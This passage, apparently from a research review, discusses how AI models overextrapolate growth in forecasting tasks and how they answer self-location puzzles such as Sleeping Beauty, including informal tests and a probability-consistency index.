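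The errors came mostly from the upper end of the ranges. More capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth, so they raised their high estimates, which were then far too high when the growth ended. In simulated epidemics that grew rapidly and then declined, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62. When growth was steady before the fall, it was +0.61. The same pattern appeared in real data on COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation. When forecasting Brazilian prices in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the inflation but still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high.

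Telling the models what the numbers represented reversed the pattern for COVID-19 but made no difference for hyperinflation. The pattern also appeared separately among OpenAI's models and among Anthropic's. Models from different companies may therefore share an error, so a panel of them may be less independent than it looks.

Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that these results have limits. They chose the data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because they already knew that the growth had ended, so the tests don't show how often models fail this way in practice. The newest model they tested was Claude Opus 4.6, and companies have since released stronger ones. The models also estimated only the 10th to the 90th percentile of each outcome, which doesn't test whether they can recognise a one-in-a-million risk. Checking that directly would take millions of forecasts with known outcomes.

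### How current AI systems answer self-location puzzles

The best-known puzzle about self-locating evidence is Sleeping Beauty. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and flip a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, after erasing her memory of Monday. When she wakes, what probability should she give to heads? "Halfers" answer 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake. "Thirders" answer 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. SIA gives 1/3, and SSA in its usual form gives 1/2.

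Philosophers still disagree about whether Beauty's probability of heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) points out that if she always guesses heads, her guess will be correct about a third of the times she is asked, but in half of the experiments. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) argues for 1/3 by imagining an outsider who meets Beauty while she is awake. It argues that he should also lower his probability of heads to 1/3, since she is awake on both days after tails but on only one after heads. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, adds dreams to the story and argues that a common version of the halfer view then contradicts itself. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends the halfer view.

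The online post *every major llm is a 1 box smoking thirder* describes an informal test in early 2026 in which seven leading models from different companies all answered 1/3 to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. The models' stated confidence changed with the wording of the question, and a proper test would repeat it thousands of times, according to the post. Claude could sometimes be persuaded to accept a "double-halfer" view, that Beauty should still answer 1/2 after learning that it is Monday, but with only 55% confidence.

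The agreement might mean that 1/3 is correct, but the post also suggests that the models may have learned this answer from the same online writing, or that training rewarded answers that human raters found thoughtful. If so, asking seven models would be little better than asking one. In another informal experiment, *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically*, GPT-5.5 distinguished between conclusions that anyone could draw from its conversation and those that depended on its being the system in that conversation. This resembles the difference between the evidence that Jack and Jill share and what only Jack can know, but a single conversation doesn't show that a model can apply the distinction reliably.

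Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) tested more systematically whether models' beliefs are consistent. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, they asked separate copies of a model for related probabilities and checked whether the answers fit together. For example, a model should never give two claims together a higher probability than either one alone. Even the best models scored well below the highest score the researchers consider possible. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of a separate set of 407 questions about decisions that involve near-copies of a model or predictions of its behaviour, so skill with such problems doesn't guarantee consistent probabilities.

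Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of AI systems on self-location puzzles. A useful test would check whether a model applies the same rule to different puzzles. For example, a model that uses SIA to answer 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty should also reject the doomsday argument.
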